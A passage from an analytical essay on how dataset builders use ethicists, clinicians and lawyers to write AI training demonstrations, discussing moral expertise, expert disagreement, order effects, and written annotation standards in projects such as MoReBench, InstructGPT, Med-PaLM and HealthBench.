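*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom thought that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. Philosophers have an obvious interest in thinking so, and the respondents disagreed about what the expertise consists of. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) defends a modest version, in which philosophers help people make better-informed choices by setting out the advantages and disadvantages of each position,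 though people may still disagree about how much each disadvantage matters. An ethicist with this kind of expertise would write good demonstrations of how to think through a dilemma but would have no special authority over how to resolve it.

### Objections to moral expertise

Anyone can test a weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that moral judgement has no independent check of this kind. A person who wants to know whether an ethicist is reliable can compare the ethicist's verdicts only with other moral verdicts, usually their own. If the two disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is mistaken.

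An ethicist's work can be partly checked. Anyone can find out whether an ethicist has the facts right, argues validly and gives the same answer to the same case on another day. Passing these tests would be some evidence of good judgement, though an ethicist could pass all of them and still start from a bad premise. This is a better defence of ethicists' expertise than comparing them to mathematicians, whose expertise nobody doubts even though few people can check their results. Unlike ethicists, mathematicians can check each other's results and nearly always end up agreeing.

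Another objection starts from how odd it seems to take moral views on trust. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Nobody would object if Eleanor had asked which bus to take, but Hills thinks that in the moral case she lacks understanding. She cannot explain why eating meat is wrong or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too.

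Defenders of deference reply that understanding isn't the only thing that matters. David Enoch argues that if deferring to someone else makes a person less likely to wrong others, refusing to defer exposes those others to extra risk for the sake of the person's own moral independence. The two positions conflict less in a dataset than in Eleanor's case, because a demonstration can include reasons as well as a verdict. If a reply sets out the considerations on each side, the user can assess them instead of having to believe or ignore a bare "it's wrong." Hills's argument therefore supports including ethicists' explanations in the data much more than it supports collecting their yes-or-no labels.

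Training an assistant on the answers of a few dozen ethicists also raises a political worry, because it lets people nobody chose influence what millions read about how to live. Ethicists' views differ somewhat from other people's. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields, and found that the ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, such as vegetarianism. The difference could reflect insight or the culture of the profession. Either way, replacing a general panel with ethicists changes the content of the answers as well as the quality of the arguments.

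David Archard rejects several of these objections in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011): that philosophers disagree too much to be experts, that nobody could identify the experts, that morality is not objective enough, and that ordinary people ignore philosophers' advice. His own objection is that moral theories have to be judged against common-sense morality, which ordinary people already have. He adds that even if philosophers do know better, respect for autonomy and democracy gives them a reason not to want deference.

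However, leaving ethicists out would not give the decision to the public, since OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors were not elected either. A builder could ask ethicists to set out the options and the arguments, and ask a representative group of the public to choose between the options where they conflict. If ethicists' verdicts were better justified, the public would have a reason to listen to them, but that alone would not give anyone the right to impose them.

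### How far philosophers agree

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey is a large source of evidence on what philosophers think. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean toward an answer, combine answers or write in their own.

The table includes two versions of the trolley problem. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The last column shows the probability that two respondents, picked at random from those who chose one of the listed answers, chose the same one.

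| Question | Answers | Two respondents match |
|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% | 76% |
| Standard trolley case | Switch 63%, don't switch 13% | 71% |
| Footbridge case | Don't push 56%, push 22% | 60% |
| Eating animals | Meat permissible 48%, vegetarianism 26%, veganism 18% | 39% |
| Moral theory (those who chose only one) | Virtue ethics 25%, consequentialism 21%, deontology 20% | 34% |

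In the last row, consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. Among philosophers who chose only one of these theories, two picked at random would agree almost exactly one third of the time, as they would if the three theories were equally popular. Including people who chose more than one, support was 37% for virtue ethics, 32% for deontology and 31% for consequentialism.

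Philosophers therefore agree much more about whether to divert the trolley than about which theory explains why. At least on cases like this one, a dataset builder can expect ethicists to disagree less about what to recommend than about how to justify it, but a demonstration usually has to contain both a recommendation and a justification.

These figures are a limited guide to what ethicists would write. The respondents came from all fields of philosophy, not just ethics. Philosophers devised the trolley cases to separate theories, so everyday questions may divide them less. More than a fifth of respondents gave some other answer to each trolley case, including people who thought the question had no single answer or needed more detail. A demonstration writer could also say so, but a fixed set of labels would hide such answers.

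In a smaller study, *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas along with the consequences of each option. They agreed closely on which option would be best for one particular person in the story (kappa 0.92), but much less on which option was preferable overall (kappa 0.32 in one set of judgements and 0.36 in another). Nothing indicates that the annotators were ethicists, but the gap suggests that even people who agree about who gains and loses often disagree about what to do.

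### Order effects in philosophers' judgements

Researchers can test whether a philosopher's verdict on the footbridge case changes for irrelevant reasons, even though nobody can check whether the verdict is true. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The pairs included trolley cases, harming someone versus failing to help, and a drunk driver who kills someone versus one who happens to hit nobody. Order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups'. People who saw the footbridge case before the standard trolley case were more likely to judge the two equivalent than people who saw them in the reverse order.

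Order also affected which general principles philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect. This suggests that the reasons an ethicist gives in a demonstration, as well as the verdict, can depend on what the ethicist happened to read beforehand.

The same researchers then tried to eliminate the effect. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other fields. Of the philosophers, 94% had doctorates and 104 were professors specialising in ethics. Each participant rated two trolley cases, presented in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

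Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other would have a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants saw the same options described by how many would die. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

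Half of the participants were told to reflect, to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine the case described differently. They also had to wait 15 seconds before they could see each question. Neither the instructions nor the delay reduced the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, said that they already had a stable opinion or considered themselves experts on the issue. Philosophers were no less affected than the comparison group. Later experiments have confirmed the findings, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

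The experiments used one of the few tests of moral judgement that don't presuppose the right answer, and they did not find the advantage that the stronger claim about expertise predicts. Ethicists' verdicts could still be better than other people's overall, because two groups can be equally swayed by order while one starts closer to the truth. Fifteen seconds of thought is also very different from how philosophers normally work, and an ethicist who has spent years on end-of-life care may have views that no questionnaire would shift. But someone hired to write demonstrations on many subjects in quick succession is in a position more like the participants'.

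Order effects cause disagreements that look like conflicts of principle but are only partly that. Two ethicists may defend opposite answers with coherent reasons because they read the prompts in different orders. Order effects are also harder to fix than ordinary slips, since asking for more care did not help. A dataset builder can give each ethicist the prompts in a different random order, then later return some prompts in a new order to see which answers change.

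### Moral facts, standpoints and attitudes

How to treat the remaining disagreement seems to depend on metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, so if two ethicists give conflicting verdicts on the same case, at least one of them is wrong. Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture or a set of basic commitments, so two ethicists with different standpoints may both be right. Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude toward it, such as disapproval, and does not report a fact. A. J. Ayer, who held a view of this kind, concluded that it is a mistake to look to moral philosophers for guidance.

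In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism, which includes views like Ayer's. A builder who wanted to settle metaethics before deciding what the dataset should encode would have to resolve another dispute among experts.

The three views seem to lead to different ways of handling a disputed case. For a realist, combining many answers may bring the result closer to the truth, just as several thermometers give a more accurate reading than one. For a relativist, a compromise between two standpoints may be true from neither, and for an expressivist, it may express an attitude that nobody has. An invented example shows how this can happen. A patient learns that she has a serious hereditary disease and forbids her doctor to tell her brother, who may have it too. Three ethicists agree that the doctor should tell him only if danger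 to a relative can justify breaking a confidence and this danger is great enough.

| | Danger can justify breaking a confidence | The danger is great enough | The doctor should tell him |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second ethicist | Yes | No | No |
| Third ethicist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three ethicists is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A demonstration built from the majority answers would state a position that none of the three holds.

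Realists should object to that answer as well, because a contradictory position cannot be true. The three views also share many other practical conclusions. On all of them, an ethicist who misread the case or contradicted an earlier answer has a reason to revise. Relativists can say that someone has misapplied their own standards, and expressivists can criticise attitudes that rest on false beliefs. Singer relied on this in "Moral Experts" (1972). In the text carried by Barnes & Noble, he replies that only a crude version of the theory makes everyone's moral views equally good, and that hardly any philosophers hold that version.

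Realism also helps less in practice than it might seem to. A realist knows that one of two conflicting ethicists is mistaken, but can't tell which without an independent check. If many ethicists share a training and a culture, they may also share errors that averaging their answers would not remove. A careful realist would have good reason to record the minority view, and so would a relativist who thinks it may be true from another standpoint. A relativist can also accept a compromise as fair to people who have to share one assistant, without calling it true.

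A realist still has more reason to keep paying for research and debate on a disputed question, because on that view there is an answer to find. A realist who trusts ethicists can also treat their majority view as evidence of the right answer, while an expressivist can treat it only as evidence of how common an attitude is among them. So metaethics affects what a builder may claim about the finished data more than how to build it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes a cautious approach that any of the three could accept. Three annotators gave a verdict and their reasons on each moral case, and the researchers used the majority verdict as a practical point of comparison and "not as moral ground truth".

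The choice can also affect the model, because a dataset that mixes standpoints without labels doesn't indicate which one applies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), summarising a roadmap by Haas and colleagues for testing moral competence, notes that language models can already answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. Realists and relativists would both want to know which perspective a given answer came from.

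### Ethicists as authors of data

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, avoided much of this by not asking ethicists to agree on verdicts. Instead, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for assessing how a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. About 64% of these experts had doctorates, counting law degrees, and the rest had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. The criteria are rubrics rather than demonstrations, but they show which parts of an answer ethicists can agree on.

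In one dilemma, a climbing team on a scientific expedition must decide whether to continue after a member shows signs of altitude sickness. An answer gains points for weighing the research against the climber's safety, reaching a clear conclusion and explaining how the reasoning supports it. It does not have to recommend turning back, and it loses points for claiming that one option is universally correct.

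The project handled disagreement between experts mainly by keeping contested claims out of its rubrics. One expert drafted each rubric, under instructions to be as neutral as possible between moral theories. A second expert revised the draft and was told to delete any criterion that relied on a claim that a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject. The research team then reviewed the result. The second expert still had some discretion. When a case depended on whether parents may occasionally punish a child, the second expert was asked to consider both sides but could decide whether to always condemn such punishment.

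To test whether the rubrics favoured one side, the team had two groups of experts write arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, with the second group defending the opposite conclusion from the first. These texts are very close to written demonstrations. High-quality arguments averaged 0.53 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, where 1 is a perfect score. With only 30 cases, the test could have missed a difference of several hundredths, but there was no sign of a large bias. Ethicists can evidently write about equally good arguments for opposite answers, as judged by other ethicists' criteria. Because the researchers assigned the conclusions, the result doesn't show how often the experts would have disagreed if they had chosen their own.

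The scores are also far below 1. Like the physicians who answered benchmark cases, philosophers writing their best argument left out much of what their colleagues had listed as important.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, question how neutral the rubrics are. They had a language model check 11,450 of the criteria against the project's rule that a criterion should apply to most good answers, not just one line of argument. The model, with a second model reviewing its work, rewrote 44% of them. Average scores for 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100. Some of that rise is due to the criteria becoming easier to meet, and a language model decided which ones were too narrow. Still, if even a good part of its corrections are right, individual experts' preferred lines of argument often remained in the rubrics after a colleague had reviewed them.

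Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. By their measure, rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in the human-written ones. They take this as evidence that models can already produce most of the considerations ethicists would raise. But the measure may be generous, because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86%, higher than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list of general considerations may match many human criteria without showing much understanding of the case. If the finding holds, ethicists add less by listing considerations than by deciding which ones matter most, and they disagree about which ones do.

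MoReBench also has a separate set of 150 dilemmas, each assigned to a named moral theory, such as Kantian deontology or Aristotelian virtue ethics. Experts wrote criteria for reasoning within that theory alone. An expert on Kant can say whether an argument is a good Kantian one without believing that Kant was right. The specialists in Islamic ethics in the project described earlier offered similar expertise. The objections in this section threaten this kind of expertise least, because colleagues can check an answer against texts and an established tradition. Models met about 65% of the Kantian criteria and about 65% of the utilitarian ones, compared with 58% for virtue ethics and 57% for a theory that bases morality on bargaining between self-interested people.

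### Ethicists, lay people and models

Several teams have compared ethicists' answers with those of other people and of models. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked 12 professional philosophers and 22 lay people to respond to new moral scenarios that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. Participants identified what mattered, weighed it, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. The researchers picked the best answer from each group for each scenario. Then 586 lay judges compared these answers and those of six language models in pairs.

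The judges did not rate the philosophers higher than the lay people on any of the five skills. The comparison was a little unfair to the philosophers, since the researchers chose from about five lay answers per scenario and only three philosophers' answers. The judges also agreed only moderately. On average, 73% of them chose the more popular answer in a pair, compared with about 64% if they had guessed. A larger problem is that untrained judges may not recognise a better moral argument. Using philosophers as judges would raise the suspicion that they were rewarding their own habits, so the experiment, like the theory, lacks an independent check.

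In work published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the well-known ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that online workers who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought.

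*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) partly answered this by adding expert judges. A panel of academics and clergy compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. But only 11 experts made these comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, which is compatible with a clear preference either way. The researchers had shown GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would be similar. This matters because *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explained models' advantage in an earlier comparison with students.

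These comparisons measure how good the advice seems to readers, not whether it is right. They also do not show that developers can do without ethicists' writing, because GPT-4 was trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns and learned partly from his advice.

Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a useful contrast because they trained it on ordinary people's moral judgements about a wide range of situations. Kilov and colleagues accept that Delphi models common moral intuitions well, but argue that this is not moral competence. They point out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes.

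The analogy works only if ethics has something like the correct answers of arithmetic, and if we can tell when the crowd gets them wrong. Even a realist who accepts the first condition has trouble with the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results give no reason to think that ethicists' quick verdicts would be steadier than the crowd's. Ethicists have a better claim to expertise in explaining what is at stake and why someone might decide either way, which a bare crowd judgement leaves out.

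## Written standards and what dataset builders report

A dataset builder can use a written standard to settle a dispute before any expert starts writing. The experts then apply the builder's decision to each case, whether or not they agree with it.

### What a standard does to agreement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions so that the builder can see how opinions vary. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief that the builder has set out in guidelines. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but they argue that a builder has to choose, because otherwise the labels neither capture the range of opinions properly nor reflect one belief consistently.

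To test the difference on hate speech, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines cut disagreement between pairs of annotators from 26% to 6%. The short definition made no clear difference, so a sentence or two of instruction may not work as a standard at all. Annotators were assigned at random, so those given detailed guidelines probably held opinions as varied as everyone else's and set them aside. Their high agreement therefore indicates that they understood the guidelines, not that they believed them. They were also choosing between only two labels, and guidelines that are enough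 for that choice may not settle much of what a written reply should say.

Without a standard, the wording of the task influences which cases look disputed. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 33 students deliberately generic instructions to judge the "quality" of chatbot replies. Two students judged each item, both by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two replies. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. But the most disputed items in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%, although the same students had judged the same replies. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since nobody repeated the task in the same format. Still, a builder who runs a small trial to find which disputes a standard should settle might find different ones by asking a different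 question.

### Rules for reading contracts

Among the well-documented cases, the most detailed standard is the one for *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of labels rather than demonstrations. It contains 510 commercial contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses of 41 kinds, such as non-compete clauses. Law students labelled the clauses after 70 to 100 hours of training, which included videos and workshops by experienced lawyers as well as quizzes. They followed more than 100 pages of rules, and three further annotators checked each label.

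The students first marked the clauses, then searched by keyword for any they had missed and reviewed each category in turn. Experienced attorneys commented on the results and, where necessary, discussed them with the students until they reached consensus. Finally, the attorneys and students reviewed clauses that a commercial AI tool had flagged but they had not. They added the correct ones and repeated the process until nearly all the tool's remaining suggestions were wrong.

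Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how often the students and attorneys disagreed before these discussions. They estimate that the work is worth over $2 million at a lawyer's rate of $500 an hour, so few builders could afford this level of checking. Like the students' labels of EU legislation described earlier, the dataset covers finding clauses but not advising clients about them.

Even a standard for finding clauses reflects a point of view. Lawyers chose the 41 categories because they pay particular attention to those clauses when reviewing a contract. Hendrycks and colleagues call one group of clauses troublesome because they restrict the buyer's or the company's ability to run the business. Lawyers who mostly represent employees or small suppliers might have chosen a different list, and their students, following 100 pages of rules, would then have agreed on how to apply that list.

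### InstructGPT's instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is still one of the better-documented cases of people writing demonstrations for a general assistant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to the contractors'.

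The researchers' preferences also affected whom they hired. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The cutoffs were about 75% agreement and a score of 6. Screening of this kind removes people who would have written something different.

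The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may not have judged equally difficult outputs, but there is no sign that screening for agreement with the researchers made the contractors agree more with each other. Unclear instructions do not seem to have been the main problem, since all 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. People can understand a standard and still disagree about more than a quarter of cases, partly because some outputs are about equally good.

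While contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about. If a user asked for a convincing false rumour about a neighbour, a contractor following the first instruction should write a good one, and the same contractor following the second should give that reply a low rating, even if their own values hadn't changed.

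Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause harm, which is what its training instructions would be expected to teach. They also suspect that the model hedges too much on simple questions partly because they told contractors to reward humility about what is known. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by training a second model under different instructions, and they call for more study of how instructions affect a model's behaviour.

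### Med-PaLM's 40 examples

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes how Google built Med-PaLM, a medical version of its model Flan-PaLM. Five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote example answers to randomly chosen health questions from the public. They then removed the examples they thought unsuitable, generally because they felt unable to write an "ideal" answer, for instance when nobody knew the information needed. The researchers used the remaining 40 examples in a training method that works with small datasets. It adjusts only a short string of numbers placed before each prompt and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

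Nine other clinicians then assessed answers to 140 different questions. They judged that 92.9% of Med-PaLM's answers were in line with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's and 92.9% of those written by clinicians. Important information was missing from 15.1% of Med-PaLM's answers, down from 47.2% of Flan-PaLM's. But 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate material, compared with 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's and 1.4% of the clinicians'. The examples apparently taught the model what a clinician's answer covers but did not make it as accurate as a clinician.

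The instruction to produce an ideal answer also affected which questions were included. If the clinicians consistently removed questions that nobody could answer, the 40 examples didn't show how to tell a patient that the answer isn't known. Such questions are not quite the same as disputed cases, in which two clinicians could each be sure their answer was ideal and still contradict each other. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* gives no count of such conflicts.

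To test their instructions for rating answers, the researchers had three clinicians rate the same sample and revised the instructions until the ratings converged. A single clinician then rated each answer. Convergence is a reasonable test of whether instructions are clear, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians had come to share a view or had learned which rating the researchers expected, and single ratings can't show whether the agreement lasted.

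### OpenAI's clinicians and taxonomies

By 2025, OpenAI was drawing on far more experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four things: write ideal responses, analyse the model's responses, rate their safety, or give general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the clinicians wrote ideal responses, how many they wrote, or how it used those responses in training.

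The written standard in this case is a set of guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. They describe the features of sensitive conversations and set out ideal and undesired behaviour for the model. OpenAI writes the taxonomies and uses them to train the model and measure its progress. Outside experts review its definitions and policies, so clinicians can influence the standard, but the company decides what it contains.

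OpenAI's published principles are general enough that few clinicians would object. For example, the model should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. Disputes tend to arise over how to apply these principles. OpenAI prints a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply gently denies this, offers calming exercises, and suggests a mental health professional and a crisis line. It doesn't state that the assistant is an AI or that it isn't a professional. Rater C, the psychiatrist who wanted such a statement in every reply, would presumably have marked it down, while Rater A might have accepted it. If the taxonomies recommend replies like this one, OpenAI has taken a side in that dispute.

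OpenAI acknowledges that "even experts sometimes disagree on what the best response looks like". Its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The 77% is close to the raw agreement that Borgohain and Mariathas found among HealthBench's physicians. If OpenAI's clinicians used both verdicts equally often, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, and it would be lower if one verdict was much more common. These figures describe ratings, and OpenAI gives no agreement figure for the ideal responses themselves and no rule for handling conflicts between them.

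OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. In its automated tests on difficult mental health conversations, the share of responses that complied with the taxonomy rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the updated one. The sizes of these improvements aren't comparable because the baseline models differ. The two results also measure different things, since the automated figure reflects only how well the model follows OpenAI's own standard.

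OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report from the same day, defines success even more explicitly in the company's terms. Its main measure is the share of outputs that OpenAI's policies do not disallow, as judged by language models. It gives no information about who wrote demonstrations or how conflicts were settled. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI confirmed that its standard pre-release checks now included tests for mental health and emotional reliance, so these policies also affect later models.

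OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists "helped inform" decisions about when to create a note and how long the model should consider it. Remembering a suicidal remark for longer may protect the user but also intrudes on their privacy, and two good psychiatrists could easily prefer different limits. OpenAI reports high average scores for the notes' relevance and accuracy, but not how much the clinicians agreed about the limits or who decided when they disagreed.

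### Physicians' answers on HealthBench

Physicians' own answers can score badly against a standard that other physicians wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes a comparison on HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. Physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, and the answers physicians wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' answers.

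In 2026, OpenAI repeated the comparison on a harder benchmark, HealthBench Professional, and gave the physicians unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. The same model scored 59.0 when it ran inside a version of ChatGPT designed for clinical work.

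OpenAI built both benchmarks and tested its own models on them. GPT-4.1 was one of the models in the first comparison and also graded the answers, although its grades matched physicians' judgements about as well as physicians matched each other. OpenAI also points out that doctors don't normally answer patients in chat messages. On the other hand, about a third of the examples in HealthBench Professional come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

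The scoring method probably explains part of the gap. As in ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark described earlier, a physician who writes a short, correct reply loses points for everything left out. Scores like these show that the physicians didn't write what the standard rewards, but they are weaker evidence that the advice was bad. They also can't settle a dispute between frameworks if the criteria already favor one of them.

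The result still matters to a builder who accepts the standard, because training a strong model to imitate unaided physicians could lower its score. The model would learn their omissions as well as their judgement. Having physicians write the criteria and correct a model's drafts may be more useful. But three psychiatrists who edit the same draft will probably produce more similar replies than three who start from scratch. Some of that similarity will come from the draft, so a builder should be careful about treating it as professional consensus.

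### Two oncologists and one set of definitions

High agreement with a standard may mean that the standard is right or only that people have followed it. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment and one of four labels. The labels are Supported, Partially Supported, Unsupported and Insufficient Information. Partially Supported means that the treatment is reasonable but an oncologist needs to review it, for example because the patient is very frail. Insufficient Information means that a fact the definitions treat as critical is missing.

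Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the benchmark's labels. Ashrafi and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult cases, including 30 on which the AI systems they tested had disagreed. Oncologist A matched the benchmark on all 50 cases, while Oncologist B matched it on 34, for a kappa of 0.55.

| Benchmark's label | Cases on which Oncologist B agreed |
|---|---|
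| Unsupported | 19 of 20 |
| Partially Supported | 8 of 10 |
| Supported | 6 of 10 |
| Insufficient Information | 1 of 10 |

The two oncologists almost always agreed about treatments that were clearly wrong. In seven of their 16 disagreements, the case left out information such as earlier treatment or how well the patient could manage daily activities. Oncologist A followed the definitions and required that information, while Oncologist B considered the genetic evidence sufficient. In three more, they differed over whether an approved drug also had to be the best choice. Another two concerned frail patients, for whom one approach was to always require a review and the other was to consider how well patients tolerate the particular drug.

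Oncologist A is very unlikely to have matched 50 labels, many of them for difficult cases, without applying the definitions closely. The result therefore supports Ashrafi and colleagues' conclusion that an independent expert can apply their framework consistently. They also take it as support for the plausibility of the labels, but this inference is weaker, because someone who applied the definitions correctly would arrive at the benchmark's labels even if the definitions were clinically poor. Oncologist A may well have agreed with the definitions, but a perfect score can't show that.

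Ashrafi and colleagues also wrote a program that labels cases by fixed rules. On the same 50 cases, its kappa with the benchmark was 0.83, far above Oncologist B's. They had refined the program after reviewing these cases, and its rules and the benchmark's labels come from the same design. The program's closer adherence to the standard is no reason to think it would be a better oncologist than Oncologist B.

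The study also does not show that Oncologist B was right. Recommending a drug without knowing what the patient has already taken could be careless, or it could reflect experience with cases where the mutation largely determines the choice. The patients were fictional, so there were no outcomes to settle the question. Ashrafi and colleagues did not make the oncologists reach a consensus and kept their disagreements as a finding.

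A model trained on Oncologist A's demonstrations would learn to ask for the missing facts, while one trained on Oncologist B's would learn to go ahead without them. OpenAI's cutoff for contractors was roughly 75% agreement with the researchers. If a builder applied the same cutoff here, Oncologist B, at 68%, would not be hired. The remaining experts would agree closely, and nobody reading the finished dataset would know that an experienced oncologist had objected to the rule.

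### The case for and against a written standard

Röttger and colleagues give several reasons to prefer a written standard when a builder needs consistent behaviour. A written standard lets people examine and challenge the chosen belief. Disagreement also helps with quality control, because it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. The builder can then correct the rule in one place, although experts may have to rewrite the demonstrations that followed the old version. Users also benefit if two people who send the same message on the same day get the same kind of help.

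The main objection to a written standard is that, in a framework disagreement, it transfers a value choice from the experts to the company, which may have a commercial interest in the outcome. If disclaimers made distressed users leave, a company could prefer Psychiatrist A's position for commercial reasons. Saying that many clinicians worked on the model could then give the company's choice undeserved professional authority.

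Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the belief a written standard encodes may ignore minority views, and that annotators fall back on personal judgement where the guidelines leave gaps. A mistake in the standard also does more damage than one expert's mistake, because everyone who follows the standard repeats it.

A defender can reply that every method requires someone to choose. A builder who writes no standard still picks the experts, the voting rule or the person who settles disputes, and those choices may be harder to see than a written rule. This is a good reply, but it depends on people being able to read the rule. Röttger and colleagues mention that 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators became public in 2021 through a whistleblower. OpenAI published long excerpts from the instructions for evaluating InstructGPT, but its 2025 announcement describes the taxonomies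 without reproducing them. Outsiders cannot challenge a standard they cannot read, though it can still be consistent and easy to revise.

A builder could also measure how much the standard overrides the experts by adapting Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Some experts would answer a sample of prompts without the standard, others would answer the same prompts with it, and the builder would publish both sets of results. If the answers hardly differ, the standard mostly records what the profession already does. If agreement jumps as it did for hate speech, the company is making many of the decisions itself. Experts could also mark any demonstration they wrote against their own judgement, which would take only a moment.

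### What the documentation leaves out

Published accounts usually describe the experts' qualifications in more detail than their disagreements.

| Project | People behind each item | What happened to conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| CUAD (labels) | A law student and three further annotators | Attorneys and students discussed them until they agreed |
| InstructGPT | One contractor for most comparisons; not stated for demonstrations | No procedure given for conflicting demonstrations |
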